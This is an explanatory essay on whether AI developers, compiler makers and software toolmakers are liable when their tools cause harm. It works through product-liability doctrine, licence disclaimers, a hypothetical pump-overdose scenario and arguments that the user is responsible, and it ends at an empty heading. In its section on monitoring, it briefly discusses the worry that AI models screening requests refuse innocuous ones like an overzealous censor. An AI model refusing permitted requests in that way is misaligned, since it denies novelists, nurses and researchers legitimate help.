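# Who answers when a tool causes harm: AI developers, compiler makers and software toolmakers under product liability

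## How the law assigns responsibility for harm done with a tool

Product liability is the branch of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that governs when the maker or seller of a product must compensate someone the product injures. It developed around goods such as cars, lathes and bottled drinks. It is harder to apply to general-purpose tools, which have many lawful uses that the maker does not choose among. One such tool is a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Compiler makers have almost never had to pay for harm caused by other people's programs. AI developers, the companies that train AI models and release them or offer access to them, now argue that they too supply general-purpose tools. Some commentators would hold the tool's user responsible, some its developer, and some the expert who relied on it. Others think no one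 is responsible for certain harms.

### From toolmaker to victim

The chain from tool to harm starts with the toolmaker. A deployer builds the tool into its own product or service, a user works with that product, and a victim is harmed. The user and victim may be the same person, as when a lathe injures its operator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain for AI and points out that each party knows different things. Developers know how their models tend to fail, but not what customers will do with them. Deployers, often smaller and less skilled than developers, adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. Users know their own work best but may never hear of weaknesses that someone further up the chain has found. Microsoft funded the project, and the paper covers regulation rather than compensation, but the paper's account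 of what each party knows also applies to lawsuits.

The developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual injury than the developer of a single-purpose system. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the developer and deployer of a single-purpose system often build it together and can foresee its likely harms.

An accountability gap exists when someone suffers a wrongful harm and cannot make any party answer or pay for it. A known side effect of careful treatment does not create a gap, because nobody has done wrong. A gap does exist if several companies contributed to a patient's wrongful injury but the patient cannot prove a case against any of them. (Philosophers debate a narrower "responsibility gap", in which no one is morally blameworthy for what a machine did.) The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,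 Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with AI harms, partly because harms are hard to trace to specific design choices.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a still longer chain, in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the model, a third adjusts it, a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. Proving each party's share is hard under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one liable party. But where that doctrine applies in full, dividing the shares is mostly the defendants' problem, and the victim's difficulty is in first proving that any one of them is liable.

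### Negligence and strict liability

The default rule is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person, the plaintiff, must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was real damage. To decide whether there was a breach, American courts often look to the Restatements, non-binding summaries of the law from the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. The Restatement provision in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* names three main factors: how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome precautions would have been. If a medical pump's software has no upper limit on the dose, the omission looks careless, because an overdose can kill and a limit costs little. An obscure fault that no reasonable test would have found does not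 suggest the same carelessness. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, a standard jury instruction, jurors consider only what the company knew or should have known.

For a long time most victims never reached these questions, because a maker owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer. Cardozo removed that barrier in New York in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and the car collapsed when the spokes of a defective wooden wheel crumbled. Buick argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer. Cardozo answered that a maker must take care, whatever the contract says, if its product will endanger life when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without new tests. Lawyers sometimes read the case as an early form of strict liability, but Goldberg and Zipursky call this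 a myth in *The Myths of MacPherson*. MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless.

Two passages in the opinion bear directly on toolmakers. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and Cardozo left open whether makers of component parts owe a duty to the final user. He also held that Buick could not simply trust a reputable supplier, because it was responsible for the finished car and had to put the parts through ordinary tests. He contrasted Buick with an employer in an earlier case who had bought a tool for a worker to use. That employer did not make tools, so relying on the toolmaker's skill was "proper and almost inevitable".

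Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. California adopted it in a case about a power tool. In 1955 William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. Two years later a piece of wood flew out of the lathe and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate screws, and the jury awarded $65,000. The manufacturer objected that Greenman had waited too long, about ten and a half months, to give the notice that sales law required. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, held that rules for commercial bargains did not apply to an injured consumer's claim against a manufacturer he had never dealt with. A manufacturer is liable when it markets a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect injures someone. The aim was to make manufacturers bear the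 cost of injuries, rather than people "who are powerless to protect themselves".

The Shopsmith had several uses, so versatility alone does not exempt a toolmaker from liability. But the tool was defective, and Greenman was using the lathe as intended. Both points are less clear when a compiler or an AI model contributes to an injury. The Restatement (Second) of Torts adopted strict product liability in section 402A in 1965, and almost every state did the same in the years that followed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software.

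### Three kinds of defect

Once carelessness is no longer at issue, the dispute is about whether the product was "defective". Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, divides defects into three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack is the usual example. Jurors in California compare the product with the maker's own design or with other typical units, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025). A plaintiff must prove the departure. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a jury had awarded $215,380 to the owner of a nearly new truck whose rear axle came loose. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial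 because nobody had asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output.

A design defect is a danger built into every copy of a product, one that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. The third kind of defect, failure to warn, is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. For both kinds, the Restatement also requires that omitting the alternative design, or the adequate instructions or warnings, leave the product "not reasonably safe".

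Courts disagree most about design defects, for which they use two tests. Tobriner (1978) set out both in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*. Ray Barker had jumped from a high-lift loader when its load seemed to tip on sloping ground, and falling lumber struck him. His experts said the machine needed stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that he had taken it onto ground too steep for it, and that belts would have slowed his escape. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. For this second test, jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design, and Tobriner put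 the burden of proof on the manufacturer because it holds the technical knowledge.

Most states are less favorable to plaintiffs. The Restatement (Third) dropped consumer expectations as a separate test of design and requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, found that only seven states still use the classic consumer expectations test, while sixteen jurisdictions combine risk-utility with proof of an alternative design. Even California now limits jurors to risk-utility when they would need expert testimony to judge the design. This limit may often apply to software, since few jurors know how a pump's code should handle a dosing limit. Most would, however, expect a pump not to deliver ten times the dose shown on its screen.

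The risk-utility test also brings back much of the negligence inquiry that strict liability was supposed to remove. Tobriner insisted that jurors judge the product and not the maker's conduct, so that a careful maker could still lose. But weighing danger against the cost of avoiding it closely resembles the test for breach in negligence, and Clune reports that the Restatement's drafters freely admitted the return to a negligence formula. Sharkey reports in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most courts now apply some form of risk-utility to design claims and a reasonableness test to warnings. An AI developer facing either claim would therefore argue mostly about what was reasonable, even if the claim were called strict liability.

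### One pump, five cases

Suppose a hospital pump delivers ten times the intended dose of a drug and injures the patient. The overdose could have happened in at least five ways.

| Case | Source of the overdose |
| --- | --- |
| A | The programmer wrote correct code, and the compiler mistranslated it. |
| B | The programmer made a mistake, and the compiler translated it faithfully. |
| C | An AI model wrote the faulty code, and the programmer accepted it. |
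| D | A nurse asked a chatbot for the dose, got a wrong answer and entered it. |
| E | A user who meant to harm the patient got help from the chatbot. |

In the first three cases the pump itself runs faulty instructions, and a court would start with the pump maker. When software sits inside a device, Scher (2013), in *Setting the Stage for a Software Liability Discussion*, explains, judges see a product that failed, even if the root cause was the software. Nor does it help the pump maker that the trouble began elsewhere. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) the Supreme Court of California held that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source". The harder question is whether anyone further up the chain must pay as well. (The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, has special rules for medical devices and component parts, which could change the analysis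 in a real case.)

Case A is hard to classify because every pump carries the same wrong instructions, which suggests a design defect, but every pump also departs from its maker's intended design, which suggests a manufacturing defect. The classification matters because a plaintiff who proves a manufacturing defect need not propose an alternative design. In a claim against the compiler maker, a court would ask whether the compiler is a product, which is disputed for software generally, and whether the mistranslation was a defect in it. If the patient also accused the pump maker of negligence, Cardozo's contrast would be relevant. The compiler is a tool that the pump maker acquired and perhaps could trust, but its output becomes part of the pump, as the wheel became part of Buick's car, and so arguably needed testing.

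In case B the compiler translated the code correctly. A court would ask whether the programmer departed from a correct specification, which looks like a manufacturing defect, or followed a bad one, which looks like a design defect. To hold the compiler maker liable, the patient would need a more ambitious argument, perhaps that a reasonably designed compiler would have flagged the suspicious line.

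The pump in case C could be identical to the one in case B, including every instruction in its code, so the claim against its maker hardly changes, but the evidence about care does. A court would consider whether anyone reviewed the code and how thoroughly the company tested it. Cardozo wrote that the duty to inspect grows with the probability of danger, so the court would also ask how often the model was known to make such errors. In a claim against the AI developer, the first difficulty is identifying the defect, because a compiler's translation can be checked against a specification, while a model answering a request in ordinary English has no comparable blueprint for each line it writes. The patient would probably need to show a safer way of designing the model or a missing warning. The court would then ask what difference the programmer's acceptance made.

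In case D the pump ran exactly as the nurse set it. A court could ask whether a reasonably careful nurse would have checked the figure against the prescription, and whether the hospital had approved the chatbot for such questions. In a warning claim against the developer, jurors using the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) would ask whether the risk was known or knowable, given the science accepted at the time. The pump maker could also be liable. The Judicial Council's consumer-expectations instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and mistyped or mistaken doses are easy to foresee. A court could ask whether the pump should have sounded an alarm.

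Case E adds a deliberate wrong. The wrongdoer is the obvious defendant but may have no money. A court deciding whether the developer is also liable would ask whether the crime was an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the maker's conduct and the harm. That would depend largely on whether the developer should have expected such a request. The court would also ask whether a safer design would have refused the request, and whether the attacker could have committed the crime without the chatbot. The Judicial Council of California's *Series 1200* includes an instruction on the comparative fault of a third person, so a jury that found the developer liable might still assign part of the responsibility to the attacker.

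## Why makers of compilers and other software tools have rarely been held liable

In case A, where the compiler mistranslated correct code, the compiler maker looks like a natural defendant. Yet general web searches turn up no reported decision that held a compiler maker liable for harm done by compiled software. A specialist case-law database might contain one, and a settlement would leave no published opinion. Legal writing about software in general also suggests that such decisions are rare. *Software Product Liability* (Levy and Bell, 1990) notes that the courts had seen few software product liability cases of any kind. FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software*, an undated guide that cites cases from the 1990s, reports finding no computer case that a plaintiff had won by proving a manufacturing defect, which is one way to classify the fault in case A.

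Licence terms and a rule limiting claims for purely financial losses protect compiler makers, who do not seem to have any special immunity. It is also hard to trace a failure to the tool, and many tools have no seller to sue.

### Disclaimers and caps

Software usually comes with a licence, a contract setting the terms of use. Without one, a customer might benefit from promises that the law adds to a sale. Levy and Bell describe two such promises under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales that American states have adopted. Goods must be reasonably fit for their general purpose. They must also suit the customer's particular purpose if the seller knew of that purpose and knew that the customer was relying on the seller's skill. A disclaimer in the licence removes these promises, and a limitation clause restricts what the customer can recover if some claim survives. Under the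 Revised Code of Washington's *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy* (2015), for example, the parties may limit the buyer to returning the goods for a refund.

GCC, a widely used free compiler, is distributed under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Section 15 of version 3 disclaims all warranties and leaves the user with the risk of poor performance and the cost of repairs. Section 16 excludes damages, and both sections apply only as far as the law allows. Some commercial compiler makers have also warned customers away from dangerous uses. Glaeser (1995), in *compiler defects and mission critical failures*, recalled a compiler whose warranty statement warned customers, roughly, not to use it for mission-critical applications. Glaeser was quoting from memory and did not name the compiler. A pump maker that ignored such a warning would struggle to argue that the compiler maker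 had promised a tool fit for medical devices.

American courts have enforced terms like these even when the vendor knew about the bug. M.A. Mortenson Company, a construction contractor, used Timberline's bidding software in December 1993 to price a hospital project in Seattle. On the day of the bid, the program displayed "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the project and learned that its price was about $1.95 million too low. After Mortenson sued, a Timberline memo dated May 26, 1993, surfaced. It was written almost seven weeks before Mortenson ordered the software. Its author reported a bug that appeared only under four conditions and did not consider it a major problem. Other customers had encountered the same bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version.

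In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), a majority of the Supreme Court of Washington enforced a licence term that capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee. Mortenson said it had never seen the licence, and at that stage of the case the judges had to assume this was true. The majority held that Mortenson had still accepted the terms by using the software, because they were on every diskette pouch and inside the manuals, and the program's opening screen referred to them. The majority also refused to call the cap unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, because Mortenson was an experienced national contractor and such clauses were standard in the software industry.

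The weakest part of the decision is its treatment of the memo. The majority relied on an earlier ruling that such clauses merely divide up "unknown or undeterminable risks", so a hidden defect that emerges after the sale cannot make them unconscionable. But Timberline already knew of this bug when it took the order. Justice Sanders dissented on the different ground that the signed purchase order was already a binding contract, and the licence that arrived with the diskettes was only a proposal to change it. He would have sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Mortenson had agreed to the change.

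In *Software Liability*, Kaner (1997), a lawyer who wanted the law to push companies towards better software, accepted such clauses when the buyer had real bargaining power. Such a buyer may want a product sooner and cheaper, and may promise in return not to sue if it turns out less reliable. Kaner objected to mass-market licences that nobody negotiates, some of which excluded liability even for serious losses from defects the publisher knew about when it shipped the product. He preferred to put the cost of a loss on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, which is often the publisher, because one repair protects every customer. But he also conceded that nobody knew how to write software without defects, and that too much pressure for perfection would bankrupt the industry.

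Courts do not always enforce licence terms that limit a vendor's liability. Woodie (2010), in *Lawsuit Raises Fear of Greater Liability Exposure for ISVs*, reports that a British judge set aside such a clause and ordered the vendor to compensate a customer for a failed hotel management system. In *Step-Saver*, an American case that the Washington majority distinguished, the buyer was a reseller that built the software into the systems it sold. It had twice refused to sign similar terms, and the vendor kept supplying it anyway. A federal appeals court held that the disclaimer and the limit on remedies printed on the package were not part of the contract. The case suggests that a deployer building on someone else's tool can sometimes avoid standard terms that would bind an ordinary user.

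### Claims for lost money

A customer facing a liability cap will usually look for a claim outside the contract, but the economic loss rule blocks most such claims for financial losses. Under the rule, someone who loses only money because a product fails, with no injury and no damage to other property, generally has to rely on contract law. The usual justification is that a buyer and a seller can agree beforehand who will bear the cost of a disappointing product and set the price accordingly, but nobody can bargain with a stranger who will later be hurt. The rule therefore usually leaves software customers with only a contract claim, which is subject to the cap.

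Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, reports that a few early suits by licensees failed. In one, *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court found no basis for imposing tort liability over a broken commercial contract and refused to recognise a new tort of "computer malpractice".

Fraud is an exception. Levy and Bell point out that a customer can recover for fraudulent misrepresentation even if it has lost only money. They cite Burroughs, a vendor that had to answer to a financial company for claiming that its computer system would suit the company's needs when it did not. The plaintiff must usually show that the false statement was intentional, though some states also allow claims for careless ones. A compiler maker that publishes a list of known bugs and promises nothing about performance gives customers little basis for either kind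 of claim.

Levy and Bell also describe a construction company that sued the maker of a spreadsheet program for $245,000, blaming a bug for its low bid on a $3 million contract. They do not name the parties, but this is very probably the case reported in The New York Times' *Software Liability Suit Is Withdrawn* (1986). In that case, a contractor named Cummings sued Lotus Development Corporation over an error that had cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lotus blamed its users' inexperience and said that the manual explained the correct procedure. Cummings dropped the suit, so no court decided who was right. Had the case continued, the economic loss rule would have been an obvious defence to any tort claim, since Cummings had lost only money.

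Levy and Bell reported an alleged bug in the program itself. A later account, *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019), mentions a Florida construction company, probably the same one, that lost almost a quarter of a million dollars by relying on "an incorrect spreadsheet". Users write spreadsheets, so on this account the fault may have been the customer's.

### Tracing a failure to the tool

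The patient in case A has a physical injury, so the economic loss rule does not bar the claim, but the claim would be hard to prove. The patient would have to show that the programmer's code was correct, that the compiler turned it into wrong instructions, and that those instructions caused the overdose. The pump maker would hold most of the evidence, including the original code, the compiler version and the settings the programmers used.

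Programmers often blame compilers for faults that lie elsewhere. In 1996, on comp.compilers, an internet discussion group for compiler specialists, Robert Duff asked for cases in which compiler bugs had caused real damage, such as a plane crash or a $100,000 loss (quoted in Kanze, 1996). Streett (1996), in *Re*, described a bug that had cost him a great deal of money. He first called it a compiler bug, then admitted that the cause was a memory problem in the supporting software that ran alongside his program.

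A year earlier, in *Re: compiler defects and mission critical failures* (1995), an engineer who had worked on a complex compiler replied to a similar question. The engineer knew of no critical failure caused by a compiler defect, even though nearly every compiler he or she had used contained bugs, and suggested that people who write critical programs heed the warranty, test exhaustively, or both. These are thirty-year-old recollections, and compiler engineers are not neutral witnesses. The same engineer had also introduced a bug that stayed hidden through 18 months of continuous testing. Accident investigators could miss such a bug too, so the shortage of known cases may partly reflect how hard these faults are to detect.

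An injured patient also has little reason to sue anyone but the pump maker, which is liable for the whole pump. The pump maker may then want the compiler maker to reimburse it, but the licence it accepted may rule that out. Timberline's licence, for example, excluded liability to the customer both for the customer's own losses and "for any other claim by any other party". If courts enforce such clauses, the loss stays with the business that chose the tool.

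### Tools without a seller

Strict liability under section 402A of the Restatement applies to businesses that sell products, but GCC is available for free, and programmers at many companies and universities have contributed to it. A patient could still allege negligence, but would need to find a contributor who owed the patient a duty of care, had been careless and could pay damages. A company that sells its own version of a free compiler is a more promising defendant.

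Free tools also leave more of the work of preventing accidents to their users. Hobbs writes in *Tool Chain* that the largest costs of using an open-source tool may be validating it and assigning an engineer to follow its bug reports. A pump maker that takes on that work also becomes the party a court would expect to have caught the error.

AI developers that charge for access cannot use this defence, but a developer that gives away its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might try to.

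### The injured stranger

A licence is a contract and generally binds only those who agree to it, so it would not usually bind a patient treated with a machine that runs the licensed software. Levy and Bell explain that injured third parties can sue in tort without a contract with the vendor. One of their examples is a computerised radiation machine whose software error led to wrong doses. Two people died and several others were seriously injured.

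A more recent example is *Holbrook v. Prodomax*, a Michigan case that Alexander (2021) describes. A worker died in an accident on a robotic assembly line, and her estate sued several companies, arguing mainly that the software running the robots had failed to protect her. The estate could bring that claim whether or not she had bought or licensed the software.

Strangers who lose only money are in a much weaker position, because they have no contract to enforce and the economic loss rule usually defeats a claim in tort. Some states allow more of these claims. Levy and Bell cite a 1989 Pennsylvania decision that let a customer sue a computer manufacturer for breach of implied warranty, although the customer had bought the system from a reseller. The disclaimers in the manufacturer's contract with the reseller did not apply to the customer.

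Even someone who accepted a licence may still have a claim for bodily injury. Under the standard text of the Uniform Commercial Code, a clause that limits damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. The presumption does not apply to commercial losses like Mortenson's.

Economists have offered a reason to treat customers and strangers differently. In *Tort Liability for Software Developers*, Beard, Ford and colleagues (2010) argue that liability should fall on whoever can control the risk at reasonable cost. They doubt that strict liability suits software that customers choose, install and operate themselves, because it would give those customers less reason to be careful. They think it may suit software hidden inside a product, such as a car's anti-lock brakes. A compiler fits both descriptions. The pump maker chooses it and can test what it produces, which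 supports leaving some of the loss with the pump maker, but the patient never sees the compiler or the code and can do nothing about either.

### What AI developers' terms add

AI developers have kept the main protections found in software licences and added some of their own. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on its Claude models. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, has a comparable Services Agreement, and the table shows the May 2025 version. The main exclusion in OpenAI's business terms, for indirect damages, was still there in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that monitors such documents.

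| Term | GPL, version 3 | Anthropic, business terms | OpenAI, business terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty | None | None for the accuracy of outputs; services come "as is" | Services will materially match their documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Limit on damages | Excludes damages altogether | No indirect losses; cap of 12 months' fees | No indirect losses; cap of 12 months' payments; exceptions include gross negligence |
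| What the developer will cover for the customer | Nothing | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| What the customer must cover for the developer | Nothing | Claims about inputs or prohibited uses | Claims about the customer's applications or content, or use in breach of the agreement |
| Checking the results | User bears the risk | Customer must evaluate outputs and warn its users | Customer must evaluate outputs |

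The caps closely resemble Timberline's, though Anthropic's applies expressly to strict product liability claims. The indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages, differ more. Both developers promise to defend a business customer if a third party complains that the service infringes its intellectual property, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend that protection to the output that customers of its programming interface use or distribute. Neither developer makes a similar promise for bodily injury, so a business whose chatbot recommends a fatal dose has no indemnity from the developer.

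Under OpenAI's agreement, the deployer may also have to cover the developer's losses. Suppose a company that pays OpenAI $2,000 a month builds a dosing chatbot on OpenAI's model, and a patient wins a $3 million judgment. If the patient collects from the company, the company can recover at most $24,000 from OpenAI unless it proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the patient collects from OpenAI, OpenAI can try to recover the full $3 million from the company, because the company's indemnity covers claims about its application and is not subject to the cap. Some courts read indemnities narrowly when the party seeking payment was itself at fault, and OpenAI would recover little if the company were insolvent.

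Anthropic's terms are narrower. A deployer must cover claims related to its own or its users' inputs, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. A deployer that followed the rules might owe Anthropic nothing for a harmful answer, although Anthropic could argue that a claim about an answer also relates to the question that prompted it.

These clauses would not ordinarily bind someone who never agreed to them. If a hospital provides the chatbot in case D, the hospital or its supplier has accepted the developer's business terms, but the patient has not. The disclaimer, the cap and the agreement to arbitrate disputes therefore give the developer no direct defence against the patient. The indemnity affects only which company ends up paying. In the European Union, the developer could not rely on a disclaimer even against an injured customer, because the revised Product Liability Directive bars makers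 from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot directly about their own medication may have agreed to its developer's terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, are "a contract between you and Anthropic" that people accept by using the service. A developer can at least invoke such terms against a user who is hurt. It is less certain that an American court would enforce a limit on damages for bodily injury, partly because the Uniform Commercial Code's presumption against such limits covers goods, and chatbots may not count as goods.

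The duty to warn users could still affect a stranger's case indirectly. Anthropic requires its business customers to tell their users that factual statements in outputs may be false and need independent checking. If the hospital passed that notice on, the developer could cite it as evidence that it had warned adequately, and the nurse would find it harder to explain why nobody checked the dose.

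## The view that the user is responsible

Software licences leave most of the risk with customers because the customers agreed to carry it. A broader view holds that whoever chooses how to use a general-purpose tool should answer for the harm, regardless of any contract. The user could be a programmer who picks a compiler, a nurse who asks a chatbot for a dose, or an attacker. The usual example is a hammer. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that a hammer "doesn't care" whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. The view rests on four separate arguments, about the tool's purpose, the user's choice, the maker's ignorance and the burden of watching everyone.

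### A tool has no purpose of its own

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, defended the neutrality of tools in a 2014 essay that took its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. If tools contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify those values by examining the tools.
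2. Nobody can identify values by examining a tool.
3. So tools contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

The trivial sense is that engineers, like everyone else, weigh things such as cost and safety when they make decisions. To conclude that the user is responsible, a supporter of neutrality must also claim that if the purpose comes entirely from the user, the blame belongs entirely to the user. Pitt makes this claim too, and thinks that people who find values in machines are looking for an excuse.

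Winner gives the best-known counterexample in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argued that the New York planner Robert Moses had made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt replies that a blueprint of an overpass shows only a number for its height, and asks where anyone can see the racism in it. Historians dispute Winner's account of Moses, but Miller accepts it for the sake of argument and says that people can find the value by asking why the bridge is so low. On his test, an object embodies a value if its function carries that value, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. His example is city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down.

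This test is hard to meet, because a bar on a bench can also serve as an armrest, and almost every compiler feature has some innocent technical reason.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, another philosopher of technology, argues that a gun changes the person who holds it by "offering specific possibilities for action". He attributes the agency in a shooting to the gun and the shooter together. Miller is sympathetic but points out that people experience the same object differently. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. The writer Geoffrey Canada recalled that carrying a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx made him feel like a superhero.

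Heyndels thinks that Miller rejects Pitt's argument for the wrong reasons. He objects instead that Pitt treats a tool as only a physical object, when it is also something people made to do a job. Historians and sociologists can establish by ordinary research what a tool was made for and what unintended effects it has. One camera, for instance, tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels adds that critics of neutrality need to show only that some technologies carry values, so they can admit that others are neutral. A compiler seems a good candidate for a neutral tool. An AI model is a weaker candidate if its developer has trained it to answer some requests and refuse others, because that training ranks some uses above others.

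The larger problem is that a tool can be neutral without its user being to blame for the harm. The Shopsmith lathe that injured William Greenman had no sinister purpose, but its manufacturer still had to pay because the lathe was defective. Even if Pitt is right that tools are neutral, his argument only helps makers whose tools aren't defective.

### The user's free choice

The second argument is that a person who freely and knowingly does wrong is to blame for the result, so the blame belongs to the user and not to the toolmaker, who did not make that choice. This seems right for a shop that sells a kitchen knife to a stranger who later stabs someone.

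If the customer announced at the till that he planned to stab someone, the shopkeeper who sold him the knife seems to be to blame as well. The customer is still fully to blame for the stabbing, so one person's full blame does not rule out another's. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland have argued that enabling harm is distinct from both doing harm and allowing it. The attacker does harm, a bystander who fails to call the police allows it, and the shopkeeper who supplies the knife enables it. In survey research with Matthew Lindauer, they found that people also treat enabling as distinct when they decide who should compensate the victim. A survey cannot settle what an enabler owes, but these findings suggest that common morality has more room for shared responsibility than the argument from choice allows.

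How much an enabler owes plausibly depends on what it knew, what would have been lost by withholding the help, and how much difference the help made. On the last point, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, recommend measuring "marginal risk", the extra danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. By that measure, work they contributed to found a low added risk from openly released models that help find security flaws, and a substantial one from models that make intimate images of people without their consent. The finding about security flaws predates much more capable models, so a court could not simply rely on it now. The measure is still useful, because a developer has enabled very little if its model gave an attacker nothing beyond what a web search would.

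The argument from choice also applies only when the user is informed, so it does not cover most accidents. A nurse who enters a wrong dose from a chatbot has chosen to trust the chatbot but not to give an overdose, and she may be less able than the developer to tell how often such answers are wrong.

### What the maker cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, supply the material for the third argument, though they stop short of its conclusion. They take the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email never sees, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They make a similar point about biological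 weapons, since most of what an attacker would need to ask concerns synthetic biology in general. The argument for holding the user responsible then runs:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the request.
2. The user knows those facts and the maker does not.
3. Nobody should answer for a harm that they could not have recognised.
4. So the user should answer for it, and the maker should not.

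Narayanan and Kapoor defend only the first two steps, and with limits. They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the context, and that models should refuse to produce it. They also set aside cases where people rely on bad medical or legal advice, for which they think studying the model itself makes sense. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model. The phishing example supports the reply in one respect, because if someone asked a model to build the fake web page as well as write the email, the request would include the harmful part.

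The second premise is much weaker when the maker hosts the tool and keeps the conversations. A host can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, and would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. In a letter to California's governor about a bill on young people's use of AI, OpenAI wrote that features including memory allow its version of ChatGPT for teenagers to "recognize concerning patterns". A company that claims this ability will find it hard to argue that it could not have known what a user was planning over several weeks. It can still argue that it could not have known the purpose of a single harmless-looking request. The argument from ignorance is much stronger for the maker of a compiler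 that runs on the customer's own computer, and for a developer whose model people download and run themselves.

The third premise has a separate problem, because a maker may know that some users will cause harm without knowing which ones. Carmakers cannot tell which drivers will crash, but they are still expected to design for crashes. Makers can also choose not to find out how their tools could be misused. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer has little incentive to test how well its model supports a real attack, because it would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers. Heyndels argues that ignorance can itself be blameworthy, and that people who create new technology for wide use have a heavy responsibility to assess the harm it might do.

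Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers profit from the good uses of AI and so, morally, should bear some of the cost of the bad ones, though they call the question of responsibility "extremely messy". They would put most defences outside the model, in places such as email scanners, and they kept that position in their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

### Watching every user

The fourth argument is that the law should not make developers liable for misuse, even if a host could look at users' conversations. Liable developers would have to prevent misuse, which would mean reading everyone's conversations and refusing anything suspicious. The loss of privacy and usefulness for innocent users would outweigh the harm prevented.

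This worry can be serious when few users are attackers. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A monitor that catches 90 of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 100,000 innocent people, among them novelists, nurses and security researchers. Staff would have to read those people's conversations to clear them, or the company would have to suspend them on suspicion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a model that screens requests itself to make similar mistakes, refusing innocuous ones "like an overzealous censor" because it lacks the context to tell them from harmful ones.

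But a duty to pay for harm is not a duty to prevent all of it. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a court could count lost privacy as one of the burdens of a precaution. Under strict liability, a developer could decide that some monitoring was not worthwhile and pay for the resulting harm. The objection is more convincing as a prediction about behaviour, since a company that fears a ruinous judgment may well restrict its users more than any court would require.

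The weight of the objection depends on the tool. A compiler maker could learn what its customers were building only if the compiler sent back their code, which few companies would tolerate. A company that hosts a chatbot receives every conversation anyway, so the question is how long it keeps the records, who may read them and what counts as grounds for suspicion.

### The Illinois bill

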